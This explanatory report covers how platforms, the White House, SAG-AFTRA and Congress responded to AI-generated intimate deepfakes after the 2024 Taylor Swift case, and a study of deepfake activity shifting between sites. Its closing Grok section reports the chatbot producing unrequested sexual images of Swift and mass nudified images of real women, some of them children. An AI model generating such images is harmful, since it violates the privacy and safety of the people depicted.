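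Interviews from 2025 help explain why reports fail before any moderator sees them. Qiwei and colleagues found that reporting forms often made people choose a single category for several kinds of abuse. One participant, whose impersonator had used stolen erotic photos to solicit sex, had to guess whether Instagram would take impersonation, harassment or sexual content most seriously. Another had to find and screenshot the images again in order to report them, and did this five more times when reports failed or the pictures reappeared. Only two of the 13 participants had dealt with Twitter, so the study is about platforms in general rather than X.

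According to the same study, legal experts still mainly recommend copyright notices to victims who took the pictures themselves. But X forwards the complaint, including the sender's full name and street address, to the person who posted the image. A woman trying to get away from an abusive former partner may not be able to take that risk.

Harlan and Jo went through the reporting process on seven platforms, including X, between February and May 2026. They found that most platforms left a reported image visible while deciding what to do, even as the Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline for removing such images came into force in the US. The researchers want platforms to remove an image as soon as someone states that it shows them without their consent, then check the claim and restore the post if the claim was wrong.

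Under that system, a shortage of moderators would harm victims less, because slow reviews would delay restoring lawful posts rather than removing abusive ones. The system would also make it easy for people to take down pictures they dislike. X already blames a rise in nudity reports on false and malicious reporting, and it would need enough staff to hear the appeals.

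## What the White House and SAG-AFTRA asked for, and what followed

On 26 January 2024, two days after the Swift images went viral, the White House and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA called for new legislation. Copyright law gave X a financial reason to remove infringing images, but no federal law gave it a financial reason to remove fake nudes.

### The White House briefing

Karen Travers of ABC News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, how concerned the White House was about this use of AI, and whether it wanted Congress to make posting such images a federal crime. Jean-Pierre said that the administration was "alarmed", according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. She said that social media companies made their own decisions about content but had "an important role to play" in enforcing their rules against misinformation and non-consensual intimate imagery. She added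 that lax enforcement disproportionately affects women and girls, who are the main targets of online harassment.

Jean-Pierre then listed steps the administration had already taken: President Biden's executive order on AI the previous autumn, his task force on online harassment, and the Justice Department's 24-hour helpline for survivors of image-based sexual abuse. The reporter repeated the question about Congress, which she hadn't answered. Jean-Pierre agreed that Congress should legislate, but she didn't name a bill or say whether posting such images should be a crime.

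Sink (2024) reported in *White House deplores ‘alarming’ sexually-explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift* that the administration was also working with AI companies on watermarks that would make generated images easier to recognise. Watermarks would have done little to help Swift, since people who searched for "Taylor Swift AI" already knew the pictures were fake.

Her remarks about platforms were only an appeal. She did not name X, set a deadline or threaten a penalty, and she had no law to enforce. Travers and Saliba (2024) noted in *Fake explicit Taylor Swift images* that no federal law would deter someone from making and sharing such deepfakes. X had already said it was doing what she asked, in a statement about removing "all identified images" that came out before the briefing.

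X blocked searches for Swift's name the next day. The White House may have added to the pressure on the company, but X never gave that as a reason. By then it also faced worldwide press coverage and a campaign by Swift's fans. The block hid search results but did not remove any posts, so it was not quite what Jean-Pierre had requested.

### The actors' union

SAG-AFTRA issued its statement the same day. The union's *New England Local News* lists it as "SAG-AFTRA Statement on Taylor Swift and George Carlin Digital Fakes". A comedy special released that month imitated Carlin, a comedian who died in 2008. The union treated the special as the work of AI, although a spokesperson for the special's creators then said a human had written it.

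VentureBeat's *SAG-AFTRA hits out at AI Taylor Swift deepfakes and George Carlin special* (2024) printed the full text of the union's statement. SAG-AFTRA called the Swift images "upsetting, harmful, and deeply concerning" and said that the "development and dissemination" of such fakes without consent "must be made illegal". It described them as a theft of privacy and of the right to autonomy, whereas it objected to the Carlin special mainly on intellectual property grounds.

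The union backed the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, a bill written by Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman from New York. The bill would have made it a federal crime to share digitally altered explicit images without consent. Offenders would have faced fines and up to ten years in prison, according to VentureBeat. The union's demand went further than the bill because it included the "development" of images, which covers making them as well as sharing them.

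SAG-AFTRA directed all the proposals in its statement at lawmakers and didn't mention X or any other platform. This left a gap, because a criminal law can punish the person who posts an image without getting the copies taken down.

Two days later, Business Insider India's *SAG-AFTRA slammed explicit AI images of Taylor Swift* (2024) pointed out that the union had itself accepted some contentious AI terms. SAG-AFTRA's members had struck for nearly four months in 2023. The contract that ended the strike requires studios to get an actor's consent before reproducing the actor's likeness with AI, and to pay for the days the actor would have worked. But studios don't need consent for some changes, such as altering lip movements to match a foreign-language soundtrack. The filmmaker Justine Bateman objected most strongly to "synthetic performers", computer-generated characters that look human and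 could replace actors. She called their inclusion "an anathema to a union contract".

The contract does limit the use of synthetic performers. A studio that uses one in place of a human actor must notify the union and offer to bargain over payment, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract* (2023). If the character has a main facial feature that viewers would recognise as a specific actor's, the studio also needs that actor's consent. But an actor who brings a claim over a synthetic performer can win only money.

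Business Insider India's story did not include a reply from the union. Union leaders had answered similar criticism from members in November 2023, saying they had "achieved the best possible deal", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023). Two months after the Swift statement, the union told members in *A.I. Consent* (2024) that a producer could refuse to hire anyone who would not agree to a digital replica. It argued that producers had always been able to do this and that actors would now at least know in advance.

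Consent that an actor must give to get a job is much weaker than the "right to autonomy" SAG-AFTRA claimed for Swift. But the union's contract with studios has little bearing on whether its demand for a law was sound, because the contract binds only the studios that sign it, and the people who posted the Swift images were not her employers.

### From Morelle's bill to the Take It Down Act

Lawmakers were working on the problem before January 2024. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) point out in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that 48 states had some kind of law against the abuse of intimate images by 2023. Congress, however, had repeatedly failed to pass a national one. Morelle had written his bill well before the Swift images spread and had renewed his campaign for it the week before they did. His spokesperson told Travers and Saliba he hoped the news about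 Swift would "help spark momentum" for a bill that addressed "her exact situation".

The Swift case brought publicity, and members of both parties called for new safeguards. On 30 January, six days after the images went viral, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. The timing suggests that the case at least hastened the bill. Despite the publicity, Congress did not enact it that year, and Morelle's bill, the other one most closely tied to the case, did not become law either.

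Congress instead passed the Take It Down Act, which cleared the House on 28 April 2025 and became law on 19 May. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove such images on request. The House voted fifteen months after the Swift images appeared, and Congress had been considering bills on intimate images before they did, so the case was at most one of several causes.

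The removal duty took effect a year later, on 19 May 2026. Platforms must give people a way to report such images and take down an image and its copies within 48 hours of a request. If a platform doesn't, the victim can report it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, according to FTC advice published by the Hays Post (*FTC*, 2026).

The 48-hour limit would not have forced X to remove the viral Swift post any sooner, because X suspended the account behind it in less than a day. The duty to remove copies would have mattered more, because users could still find them on X the following week.

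Private individuals stand to gain more from the law than Swift would have. If real people had sent the Michigan audit's 25 nudity reports after May 2026, X would have broken the law each time it ignored one. But a copyright owner can sue, whereas the FTC advises victims whose removal requests have failed to contact the agency, which must then decide whether to act.

On 20 May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites, urging them to comply, Newsroom America reported. A warning letter is not a finding that a site broke the law, and the summary did not identify the recipients. X's published figures don't include removal times, so they can't show whether X complies. Harlan and colleagues called the approach of the platforms they reviewed entirely reactive. They wanted the same reporting categories on every platform and clearer updates for people who report images, and they warned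 that any improvement would depend on enforcement.

### What happened on other sites

A week after the House approved the Take It Down Act, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for deepfake pornography, shut down. The site said it closed because a service provider had permanently withdrawn, and nobody has confirmed that the act was the reason. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied whether the vote and the shutdown together reduced deepfake pornography elsewhere or just moved it.

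The researchers collected weekly figures from November 2024 to September 2025 for three other sites. One was the anonymous message board 4chan, and they called the other two Website A and Website B because publicity could send those sites visitors. On each site, they compared the sections where people shared or requested deepfakes with sections for other kinds of pornography.

Their method, synthetic control, estimates what would have happened without the two events. For each deepfake section, the researchers weighted other sections of the same site so that their combined weekly total matched the deepfake section's as closely as possible before 28 April 2025. They then used the same weights to predict its activity afterwards. As an invented example, if they predicted 800 posts for one week and users made 1,500, the estimated effect would be 700 extra posts.

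To check whether chance could explain such a gap, they repeated the calculation for each of the 26 comparison sections, as if the events had affected that section instead. If the deepfake section departed from its prediction more sharply than all the others, its p-value was 1 in 27, or 0.037. A lower p-value means chance is a less likely explanation.

| Site and section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference from prediction | p-value |
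|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | posts | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

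The increase on Website A was large for a deepfake section that averaged only about 1,500 posts a week over the whole study. The 4chan result is statistically weaker because, with only ten sections to compare, the test could not produce a p-value below 0.100. The researchers also read the opening posts of 1,000 threads in 4chan's request section and found that 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake. Most of these requests seemed to concern private individuals, often the users' girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

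Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved deepfake activity between sites rather than suppressing it. They compare this with 2018, when Congress passed two laws against sex trafficking and two large sites for sex advertisements closed. Within months, advertising had grown on sites outside US jurisdiction. MrDeepfakes itself had opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum.

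The study gives good evidence that deepfake activity did not collapse, but it is less convincing on why activity rose. The increase on Website A began in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the law or been affected by a 16 March UK deadline for online safety assessments. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote, because of a hack or other fault that the researchers describe only as an incident.

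Better or easier-to-use image generators could have had the same effect. They would have increased posts in the AI sections but not in the comparison sections, and under this method, the difference would have looked like an effect of the law. Website B's "AI-generated" label also covers more than deepfakes, because it can include pictures of people who don't exist. There was no significant change under its "Fakes" label, which is specifically for images altered to look like someone else.

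The study also did not test the duty to remove images, which began eight months after its data ended. Website A does not appear to honour removal requests, and posts on 4chan often disappear before anyone could process a request. The law is more likely to work on X, because regulators can more easily put pressure on a company with offices, advertisers and a well-known owner.

The study counted posts and contributors, not viewers. If X removed a deepfake and someone then posted it on a specialist forum, the number of posts would stay the same, but far fewer people might see the deepfake. X's trending list had shown the phrase "Taylor Swift AI" to people who had no interest in deepfakes, and a specialist forum can't do that on the same scale. Removing images from X could therefore protect victims even if it did not reduce the number of deepfakes.

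### Grok

The images that spread on X in January 2024 had been made with other companies' tools. By 2025 X had a built-in chatbot, Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, that could generate and edit pictures. In August 2025 The Verge reported that Grok had produced sexual images of Swift even though the reporter had not asked for nudity.

The problem became much larger at the end of that year, when X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of them showed children. An analysis reported by Bloomberg estimated that over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026, Grok produced 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, 84 times the output of the five largest deepfake websites combined.

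At that rate, Grok would have made about 161,000 such images in a day, more than the number of posts X removed for non-consensual nudity in the second half of 2024. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a picture of someone in a bikini may not count as nudity under X's rule, but they suggest how hard it would be for moderators to keep up by reviewing images one at a time. X's rule of suspending the original poster was also awkward to apply when the poster was the company's own chatbot.

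Musk at first treated the trend as a joke. He asked Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and replied "perfect" to the result, Mike Masnick recalled at Techdirt. As reports about images of children spread, Musk said anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

X then restricted the tool in stages. On 9 January it stopped Grok's account from posting images in reply to users without a paid subscription, but everyone could still edit pictures through another feature on X or in the separate Grok app. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia and the Philippines soon followed. On 12 January Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation. Two days later, X announced that users could no longer put real people in revealing clothing with Grok.

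Governments got a promise from X within days of blocking the chatbot or opening investigations, although press coverage was also intense. But CBS News reported on 26 January that verified X users and people using the separate app could still make such images. In June, Wired found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. By then all three countries had lifted their blocks, the Philippines after five days and Indonesia after about three weeks.

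Regulators have taken longer to reach conclusions. In February 2026, Paris prosecutors searched X's French offices and summoned Musk to an April hearing, which he did not attend. Data protection authorities in the UK and Ireland opened investigations that same February. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. That spring, Canadian MPs had amended a criminal justice bill to cover AI-generated and "nearly nude" pictures, because a law limited to nudity might not have covered many of Grok's images.

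In the United States, the ban on publishing non-consensual intimate images was already in force during the Grok scandal, but the duty to remove them within 48 hours would not take effect for another four months. Victims therefore relied mainly on lawsuits. Three teenagers in Tennessee sued xAI in March over sexual images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them, and the city of Baltimore sued under consumer protection law. Techdirt reported that xAI sued one of Grok's users over child sexual abuse material in July, while defending itself against such claims.

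The same month, xAI asked a court to block a Minnesota law that bans "nudification" technology, tools that make a clothed person appear naked. Masnick, writing at Techdirt, called such apps harmful but thought Minnesota's ban was drafted far too broadly and clearly unconstitutional. The case bears on SAG-AFTRA's demand to outlaw making intimate deepfakes as well as publishing them. The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish them, but Congress has not outlawed making them.
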